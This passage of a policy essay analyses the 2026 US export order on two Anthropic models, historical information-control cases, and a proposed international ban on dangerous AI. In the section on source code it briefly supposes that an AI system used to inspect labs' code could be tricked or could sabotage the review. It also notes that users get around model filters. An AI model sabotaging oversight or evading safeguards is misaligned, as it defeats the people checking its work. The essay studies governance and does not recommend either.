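A programmer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in her code gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use is not an export, because a company providing computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

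There are two ways to argue that an export takes place anyway. The narrower argument is that an answer containing controlled technical information is itself an export. This fits existing law fairly well, but an answer that helps fix a bug in an online shop would hardly ever qualify.

Lutnick's order depended on the broader argument, which treats access to the model as a release of the model itself. But a person normally releases technology by revealing it, and someone who reads a model's answers does not learn its weights. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organization that studies AI law, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He thought its legal authorities were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those used remotely.

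The broader argument makes more sense as policy, because a law that covers only the file leaves out the way most people use these models. But Congress would have to decide whether to extend the law that far.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have partly addressed this by letting the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export and transfer. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centers.

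Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power in June. This is not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already has. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau itself had called for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed one. The bill had not become law by mid-November. Even if it had passed before June, the department would have had to show that Fable 5 was an item its regulations covered.

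Bullock also raised the First Amendment. The older decisions on code help Anthropic less than they would help someone posting a program online, because the company kept its weights private. Anthropic might instead have argued that the model's answers are speech, or that its users have a right to receive them. Those would have been new questions for a court, and Anthropic did not sue over the order.

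### Who lost access

The order was fast but imprecise. Its stated purpose was to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, but it cut off American customers who had a right to use them. It also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers and was evaluating these two at the time.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product around Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 the company sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That may have been exaggerated, since Anthropic's other models were still available, but a small company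 can lose customers quickly when a competitor has better tools.

Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. The suit would have been hard to win, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. Legion probably would have had to prove that Lutnick had no power to issue the order or had violated the Constitution, not just that he had used bad judgment. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether the government can treat the use of a hosted model as an export.

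### How the government lifted the order

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials in Washington, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, which Fortune (2026) counted at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable 5 remained restricted. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is understandable because the government could check a list of organizations but not the whole public.

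Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that the company had agreed to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and computing power to test them. Some of these commitments extended work that the company was already doing.

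Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why officials issued an emergency order over the old ones, unless they learned of this assessment only afterward. The government did not say which change persuaded it to lift the controls.

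### Objections in Congress

On June 18, while both models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believed the Act required, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access. The question about other models was probably the most awkward, because if freely available models could do the same things, the order did Anthropic a great deal of harm for very little protection.

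Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order came one day after Jassy's call, which suggests that the call mattered. But if the National Security Agency had already been asking for controls, the call may have hastened a decision that some officials wanted anyway.

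Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said it did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. This makes the letters useful in an emergency, but it also means the Commerce Department can impose a worldwide restriction with less outside review than an application to export a single machine receives.

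Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all of them. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. He had a point, because a rule takes longer to write than a letter and may be out of date when it appears. But a developer that cannot find out what would trigger an order can avoid one only by asking officials for approval before every release.

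### After the withdrawal

Some developers had already begun to do that. President Trump's executive order of June 2, ten days before the letter, invited companies to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. It also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

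Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. His statement suggests that the process is not entirely voluntary. The June order may therefore have influenced companies more after its withdrawal than during the 18 days it was in force, at least those operating in the United States.

Anthropic's position remained uncertain because Lutnick, in his final letter, reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion, so it was hardly neutral, but these criticisms are fair. Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through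 a fair and transparent process set out in law, but no such law existed.

The department does not appear to have followed the letter with a general rule on access to models. Mayer Brown had raised the possibility of a public listing in the temporary category that the department used for satellite-imagery software in 2020. Instead, the department's November 2026 rule dealt with remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of that rule, for much the same reason that lawyers doubted the June order.

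Congress was also focused on chips at the end of the year. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes efforts to add chip export controls to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wanted Congress to go further and give the government explicit authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk.

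## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the ten cases. Each row summarizes a whole regime or dispute. The exemption column gives the main way a holder could share the information without asking permission.

| Case | Object controlled | Act restricted | Who held the information | Main exemption | How breaches came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
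| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapon and material information | Sharing it, and perhaps keeping it | Government laboratories and a few companies | Declassified information | Inventors sought permits, patents or contracts | Still in force |
| *The Progressive* | Article on the hydrogen bomb | Publication | A freelance writer and a magazine | None that the judge accepted | The editors and an academic sent in the draft | Published after six months |
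| Roth | Military drone data | Release to foreigners | A professor and a small company | Fundamental research | Probably his university, after he asked about a second foreign student | Four-year sentence |
| Encryption and gun files | Software and design files | Export, including posting online | Programmers and designers, then anyone with a copy | Published information, with exceptions | People posted the files openly | Encryption rules relaxed; some limits on gun files remain |
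| Intrusion software | Tools and know-how for hacking | Export | Spyware companies and security researchers | Published software; later, reporting of flaws | An intruder leaked one company's files | Rules narrowed; spyware sales continue |
| Missile know-how | Engine technology and advice on failures | Transfer to India and China | A few engineering organizations | Published information and basic research | A trade paper reported the advice to China | India delayed; China got the advice |
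| H5N1 | Unpublished flu paper | Sending it to a foreign journal | Two research groups and their reviewers | Basic research | The scientist had announced his results | License granted; paper published |
| Resolution 1540 | Weapons-related technology | Uncontrolled export | Companies and individuals in every country | Left to national law | States report on their own laws | Nearly all report; many lack full controls |
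| 2025 AI rule | Weights of the largest closed models | Export | A handful of developers | Published weights | Nobody enforced the rule | Withdrawn |
| June 2026 order | Two Anthropic models | Access by foreigners | One developer | None at first | No known breach | Withdrawn after 18 days |

In these cases, governments usually learned of the information because someone asked them for permission or made it public. No customs officer found any of it at a border.

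### How officials find out

This pattern appears to be common in American enforcement. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the State Department received 8,547 voluntary disclosures of possible ITAR violations between fiscal years 2013 and 2021. It demanded information from exporters in another 505 cases and found 85 possible violations by checking how foreign buyers used American arms. Exporters volunteered about 94 percent of the total. The figures include cases involving hardware, and the department could not say how many involved defense services, such as training foreign soldiers or giving them technical help.

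Exporters have a good reason to report their own violations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*, doing so counts in a company's favor, and deliberately concealing a significant violation counts against it. The violations they report are mostly honest mistakes. JD Supra's *Avoiding the Misclassification Mess* describes a year in which the State Department received nearly 600 disclosures, the vast majority about technical data and hardware that exporters had misclassified.

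The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) reviewed ten years of reports from universities. At least nine reports involved deemed exports, four of them to Iranians, which is about one a year from the whole American university system. The universities had often misunderstood the rules, so the low number is more likely due to violations going unnoticed or unreported than to very good compliance.

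Self-disclosure can also expose a deliberate crime when an employer reports its own employee. Héau and Brockmann describe Jonathan Soong, who sold software licenses for a nonprofit space research association and also screened its customers for export compliance. He used an intermediary to sell flight-modeling software to a Chinese university that was under US export restrictions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Company Avoids Criminal Prosecution After Self Disclosure of Export Control Violation* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the employee diverted license fees to his own account and fabricated evidence when confronted. The employer reported the violations and avoided prosecution, while Soong got 20 months in prison.

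Audits and intelligence can find transfers that nobody reports, but border checks rarely do. Bauer and Bromley's *Investigating and prosecuting export control violations* (2019) explains that to catch someone carrying controlled data on a flash drive, officers would have to stop the right traveler, search the drive and recognize the files. The study recommends examining companies' emails, server logs, help-desk reports and invoices, but few countries had auditors who specialized in export controls. The study found no case of an EU country prosecuting an intangible transfer.

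An audit also depends on the company's records, which may be false (SIPRI 2018). Know-how passed on in person is even harder to detect, so some governments screen people before they gain access to it. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get a certificate before they start. France requires a security clearance for work in certain protected fields, whatever the researcher's nationality. Dutch courts have ruled that screening students by nationality is discriminatory unless an international obligation, such as UN sanctions, requires it.

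Screening can also miss information that applicants have already submitted. In 2015 Norway expelled Hamid Reza Karimi, an Iranian-German professor, and his Chinese doctoral student over research useful for hypersonic missiles. The student had submitted their joint papers with his application for a residence permit. Héau and Brockmann think a more thorough visa check would have helped.

### Transfers that leave no case

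Undetected transfers leave no cases to study, and many detected ones leave little public trace. According to the GAO, exporters sent the State Department 8,547 disclosures over nine years, and the department brought 16 civil enforcement actions for ITAR violations in that time. The Justice Department pursued at least 11 cases involving defense services. Its officials thought the true number was probably higher, partly because prosecutors often charge people under other laws. Intelligence services may also prefer to watch or disrupt a transfer rather than have it prosecuted, since a trial could expose their sources.

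Changes in the number of reports are therefore hard to interpret. European Sanctions' *Self-disclosures of arms exports violations to US DDTC declines* (2020) reports that annual disclosures to the State Department had fallen from 2,027 in 2013 to 654. Exporters may have become more careful or less candid, or the department may have controlled fewer items after moving many to the Commerce Department's rules.

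Comparing countries is no easier. Of the cases listed in Héau and Brockmann's annex, 17 involve technology from the United States, two from Britain, and one each from India and Norway. Countries also define a breach differently. According to SIPRI, in 2018 Germany treated moving controlled data to a server outside the EU as an export. Britain looked at where the person reading the data was, so the same upload could need a license in Germany but not in Britain.

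Undetected thefts are missing from the record, which probably makes secrecy look more effective than it is. The known cases involve many careless companies, open publishers and people who asked for permission, but probably too few competent spies. This bias matters less for published information, since anyone can see that it was disclosed.

### Holders who depend on the state

Controls seem to work better when few people have the information and those people depend on the state. The companies that stopped their centrifuge research in the 1960s held government access permits, and Silex wanted American customers. Anthropic also obeyed the June 2026 order within hours. Encryption was much harder to control because programmers in dozens of countries could write it, and most of them needed nothing from the US government.

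A holder's dependence on the government trying to control the information probably matters more than the number of holders. Few people had Howard Morland's article, but *The Progressive* needed no license or contract from the Energy Department, and its editors refused both a rewrite and mediation. Russia's space agency was a single supplier, and it gave in to Washington over rocket engines for India because Moscow wanted other things from the United States.

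Spyware companies were few and needed export licenses, but governments were also their customers and did not always want to restrain them. Companies can also move their work to other countries. According to SIPRI, Germany reportedly required the spyware company Gamma to get a separate license for each export of intrusion software. Gamma's parent group later reportedly moved this work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

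Disclosures by trusted insiders are the strongest evidence against relying on a small group to keep information secret. A. Q. Khan had access to Dutch centrifuge designs and took them. Hughes and Loral depended on export licenses for their satellite business, but their engineers still advised China. A small group gives investigators fewer suspects, but one member can pass on everything he knows.

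### What publication ends

Publication usually ends a control, partly because most of the rules exempt published information. Charles Hansen's letter ended the case against *The Progressive*, and PGP spread abroad despite a criminal investigation. Héau and Brockmann list an American case from 2009 in which the Georgia Institute of Technology posted restricted course material about infrared technology for weapons on the internet. People in China, Iran and Pakistan downloaded it, and the only action anyone took was to disclose the breach.

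Gun files are the main exception, because federal and New Jersey law still restrict some of them. These rules make official copies harder to get and may deter some people, but they cannot remove copies already in circulation.

Researchers also know more than they publish. A Norwegian court first overturned the expulsions, including Karimi's, accepting that the work was basic research. The appeal court disagreed in Karimi's case and held that the illegal transfer was the research collaboration, not the published articles. A government may therefore be able to restrict teaching and joint work on a subject after the main papers have appeared, though it will have trouble finding out what researchers tell each other.

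### Scarce materials and practical skill

Controls on knowledge cause more delay when the recipient also lacks a scarce material or a practical skill. Libya lacked enriched uranium, and India lacked experience in making cryogenic engines. By contrast, people who downloaded PGP needed only a computer, and those who downloaded the Liberator files could use a 3D printer in place of much of a gunsmith's skill.

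It is harder to say how much of the delay comes from secrecy. Libya failed even though it had the designs, so its failure is better evidence for controlling materials and equipment than for controlling information. India's engine is a better test of secrecy because missing know-how was the main obstacle, though the length of the delay is only a rough estimate. The H5N1 dispute provides no test, since the paper came out in full and there is no known attempt to misuse it.

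The Chinese launch failures show the limits of relying on practical skill as a barrier. China already had the factories and engineers, so a few meetings with foreign experts probably supplied what it lacked. Software can also replace some of the skill, as the theft of Arrow Tech's projectile program suggests. But Héau and Brockmann note that developing specialized software, such as that for hypersonic wind-tunnel tests, is still a barrier for countries starting a missile program. Controlling such software could cause real delay until someone steals a copy or writes a substitute.

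### Who gets a definition narrowed

Governments often narrow broad definitions after legitimate users protest. Security researchers and technology companies won exemptions from the controls on intrusion software, and software companies helped get encryption controls relaxed. Universities and employers stopped the Commerce Department from using country of birth in deemed-export decisions. Governments may also narrow a rule when negotiating with each other. According to SIPRI, Western governments in the Cold War export committee agreed in the early 1990s to control only technology "required" for a listed item. The Wassenaar Arrangement later adopted this approach.

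But protest does not always work. The Dutch government kept its license requirement after virologists objected to it. The definition of Restricted Data is still almost as broad as it was in 1946, and ITAR still counts former citizenships despite years of complaints. Some controls have also expanded. The Australia Group extended its control on DNA synthesizers in 2025, and Norway began tightening its rules on knowledge transfers after Karimi's case and a similar one.

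Protests against a rule seem to succeed most often when the rule threatens large exports or the daily work of a large industry. Virologists working on listed pathogens are a much smaller group. This is a poor way to find the right definition, because the size of a group doesn't show whether its objection is good.

### Licensing and prohibition

Most of these controls are licensing systems, which let approved recipients have the information, rather than prohibitions, which let nobody have it. The missile regime uses both, since governments may license exports of large rockets in rare cases but never exports of the factories that make them.

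A licensing system can work as intended while the information spreads, because it has to keep the information only from the wrong people. The Commerce Department approved nearly every deemed-export application in fiscal 2001, and the Dutch government approved Ron Fouchier's paper. A good record of licensing is therefore weak evidence that a government could enforce a ban, which fails if anyone gets the information.

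Only the Atomic Energy Act comes close to restricting the creation of information as well as its transfer. Even so, it let government laboratories continue to design weapons and let companies with access permits use some of the secrets. The government therefore always had people who could recognize a dangerous design and were allowed to read it.

The other cases are further from a complete ban. Resolution 1540 requires states to forbid private groups from making or possessing weapons of mass destruction, but it requires only controls on the related technology. The injunction against *The Progressive* prohibited publication of particular information for six months, while government scientists kept using it. No government in the ten cases forbade everyone, including itself, from producing a kind of information.

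A complete ban would also be harder to monitor than licensing. License applicants tell the government what they have and who wants it, and companies that hope for more licenses have a reason to keep records and report their mistakes. A ban would eliminate these applications, and people with forbidden information would have less to gain by coming forward. The high rate of self-reporting under ITAR comes from exporters with lawful businesses to protect, so a government could not count on the same cooperation under a ban.

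## What the precedents imply for a ban on AI capabilities

If a group of governments agreed to ban everyone, including their own laboratories, from developing or releasing an AI model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the ban would be broader than any prohibition in the ten cases.

Governments would first have trouble telling which models the ban covers. Officials can test a finished model, but by then the developer of a banned model has already broken the ban on development, perhaps without meaning to. The ban would also need at least one exception, to let testers keep a model while they examine it.

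The 2025 export control avoided this problem by counting the operations used in training. A detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does the same. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer a limit based on capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their proposal targets superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, but a ban on bioweapon models would have to deal with the same four things: weights, source code, training methods and hosted access.

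### Model weights

Before a banned model is released, only its developer and perhaps a cloud company would hold the weights. The ban would prohibit them from creating, keeping or passing on the weights. The theft of Arrow Tech's projectile software is a good precedent for closed weights, because whoever takes the file gets a working product without learning how to make one. PGP and the Liberator files are better precedents for published weights.

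Officials would notice a publication within hours, but they might never learn of a theft. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A developer that promised to delete its weights couldn't prove that no copy remained. The Swiss government had the same difficulty with weapon designs in its own archives.

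Using a model's weights takes fewer additional resources than using a weapon design. A bomb drawing is useless without uranium, whereas running a model takes only chips, and far fewer than training it. Someone making a biological weapon would still need laboratory materials and practical skill, though the model might supply part of the skill.

A ban on weights therefore has to take effect before anyone publishes them. Scher and colleagues accept this. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit in the MIRI draft and published the weights of many. The draft does not ban the use of those models, only large amounts of further training.

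### Source code

The encryption disputes are the obvious precedent for source code. Many people already have code for training models, so a ban would have to forbid them from writing or posting certain programs. Officials could easily find posted code, but they would need inspectors or informants to find private code. In the United States, the ban would also face the objection that source code is speech.

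Encryption source code was close to a finished product, since anyone who compiled it could encrypt messages. AI training code, by contrast, produces nothing without data and a great many chips. The same code can also train a model to answer medical questions or to help with weapons, just as the same hacking techniques serve attackers and defenders. A ban on training code would probably cause a lot of trouble and provide very little protection.

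Inspecting the code would be more useful. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all the code at the companies most capable of breaking a ban and report only forbidden work, which would protect their other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. He also considers that the system might try to sabotage the review.

### Training methods

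Training methods resemble Restricted Data and missile know-how. A ban would have to cover research and teaching as well as publication. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

Breaches would be hard to detect. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need far more chips to find out which ones work at scale, and officials have a better chance of noticing those tests.

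India's delay over rocket engines is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because much of what India lacked was practical skill. According to Scher, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. In that respect they are more like the graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940, though far more people today could rediscover a missing AI method.

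### Hosted access

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is the only close precedent for a ban on hosted access. A ban would forbid the developer, which holds the model, to offer the service, and officials could check compliance by opening an account. A ban covering all users would also avoid the order's worst practical problem, which was that the developer had to work out which users were foreign.

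A ban on AI capabilities would need to specify whether it covers everything a model can do or only what customers can get from it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* makes a similar distinction under the Atomic Energy Act. It suggests that if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights themselves might be secret from their creation. If a company can filter a closed model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret.

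If the ban followed this distinction, a company could keep a dangerous model as long as its filters worked. That seems too lenient, since users find ways around filters and a thief could take the weights without the filters. A ban on development should probably cover the underlying model.

A secret laboratory would also be harder to control than Anthropic, because it could use its model without ever offering it to customers. Scher proposes programs that check for forbidden work on chips that inspectors already monitor. But a model needs relatively few chips to run, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster to be confident that no such work was happening. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

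### The MIRI draft and Restricted Data

MIRI's draft is motivated by the extreme forecast in its *Summary* (2026) that "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a facility open to inspectors.

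The draft also restricts research, because better methods could make up for having fewer chips. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

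Scher and colleagues cite Restricted Data, deemed exports, ITAR and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. They say the precedents show that such measures are feasible, not that they will work. This is fair, but most of these laws do much less than the draft requires. The draft would restrict what Americans can tell each other, while the deemed-export rule only restricts what they can tell foreigners. Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act depend on an inventor sending the government a patent application. Restricted Data is the closest match, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its constitutionality is unsettled.

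Governments would try to detect forbidden research by interviewing AI researchers, tracking where former researchers work, and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues also suggest incentives, citing an international center founded in 1994 that kept Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. This is one of their more attractive ideas, because a researcher who loses a career to the ban has a good reason to continue in secret, and another job would weaken that reason.

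Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already forbid the release of some models, and they want the government to publish clear thresholds and explain how developers should test for nuclear secrets. But they end by doubting that restricting information is the right approach. Howard Morland and a Princeton undergraduate had already assembled restricted information from public sources. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people have models that can do the same, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps in building a weapon, as controls on uranium already do for nuclear weapons.

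### Openness, defense and civil liberty

Restrictions on research would make it harder for outsiders to check what companies and governments claim about AI. The physicists at Argonne could question the government's case against *The Progressive* because they had read the article. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. Congress had the same trouble keeping the Atomic Energy Act narrow in 1946.

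Another objection is that defenders need dangerous capabilities too. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have an advantage for a while. This is a stronger argument for banning a model that helps make pathogens than for banning one that finds software flaws. The June order, for example, interrupted organizations that were using Mythos 5 to fix such flaws.

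The draft's effect on civil liberties is harder to defend. Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes sting operations, lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' work devices. He warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression, and notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more. That response will persuade only people who accept their forecast, and it doesn't justify every measure on the list. Rewarding whistleblowers would be much less intrusive. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

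### How quickly a threshold decays

A fixed limit on training operations becomes weaker over time because developers learn to get the same capability from less computing. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the capability would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, so a ban with a threshold still set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

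Newer estimates are higher. A newsletter published by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives its author's best guess as a factor of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025, whereas the study by Ho and colleagues covered models from 2012 to 2023. It finds a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how it combines the data.

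The table tracks a capability that initially requires 10²⁶ operations, or about 30,000 H100s running for a little over three months.

| Yearly factor | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | H100s for a run of the same length after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 3,300 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | About 300 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | About 8 |

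The training run would take a little over three years on MIRI's 16 H100s at a factor of ten, and almost seven at a factor of three.

These rates might not continue under a ban. The Epoch AI newsletter argues that much of the progress may come from better training data, including text generated by stronger models, and developers would have less of it if nobody could build stronger models. Some methods also save more computing in large training runs than in small ones, so the requirement might take longer to shrink to a few chips than the table implies. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2.

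A ban on research is meant to slow this decay. Scher guesses that it would cut effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a yearly factor of ten would become about 1.26. The capability would still need 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, so the threshold would last far longer. But Scher calls his estimate speculative, and he expects more of the research to be done by AI systems, which are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

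Published models could undermine a ban sooner than this decay would. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. If the computation needed to train a comparable model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would still take 6.9 × 10²⁵ four months later. If it falls by a factor of ten, the model would take 4.6 × 10²⁵. So if one country's developers obeyed the ban and foreign publishers did not, people could probably download a comparable model long before most of them could afford to train one.

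The four-month average comes from general tests, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability. It was also measured while the leading companies were advancing. If they stopped, publishers that learn from their models might slow down too.

The published models also show that the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of ability. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, whose weights it published in January 2026. The model scored about the same as Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released six months earlier and trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-5, another closed model, scored slightly higher than both and was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. The estimates for the two closed models are speculative, but if they are roughly right, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would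 have covered Grok 4 but not the other two.

### Is a ban futile?

Information controls don't always fail. The American centrifuge companies stopped their research when asked, and the lack of Russian know-how probably delayed India's rocket engine by years. But PGP, the Liberator and Morland's article strongly support the premise that a government can't recall information after publication, and A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs supports the premise that one trusted insider can defeat secrecy.

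The cases also don't support the argument's premise that a control is worthless if it eventually fails. The value of a secret often depends on when it gets out. The graphite measurement, for example, only had to stay secret until the end of the war.

The futility argument is much stronger against a ban that must never fail. Scher and colleagues set that standard for superintelligence, and none of the ten cases gives much reason to think information controls could meet it. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtained nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had inspectors and uranium controls to support it. Their draft therefore combines secrecy with inspections and sanctions, and allows military attacks on data centers as a last resort.

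### Can delay make a ban workable?

Supporters of a ban can argue that only a few developers can build the most capable models, so governments could find them and gain useful time even if the ban eventually failed. The cases partly support this, since Anthropic and the centrifuge companies gave way to a government they depended on. But the developers who can build these models don't all depend on the same government. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps two years.

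Longer delays are possible, but the precedents for them involved scarce materials or skills that took years to learn. AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and inspectors can count them. Controlling chips becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. There are few capable developers partly because few organizations can afford 30,000 H100s, but many more could afford the chips if training took only 300.

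A workable ban would therefore have to rely mainly on controlling chips. Limits on research could slow the rate at which the threshold becomes less effective, but officials would still have to lower it regularly, as the MIRI draft allows. If a company released a dangerous service anyway, control over hosted access would let officials shut it down quickly. The ban would also have to bind companies that publish weights, including those in China, before they trained a forbidden model.

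How long a delay governments need depends on what they want to do with the time. A few years might be enough to improve vaccines and disease monitoring before a model that could help make a biological weapon became widely available. Scher and colleagues want time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. The precedents support a ban meant to gain a few years much better than one meant to gain decades.
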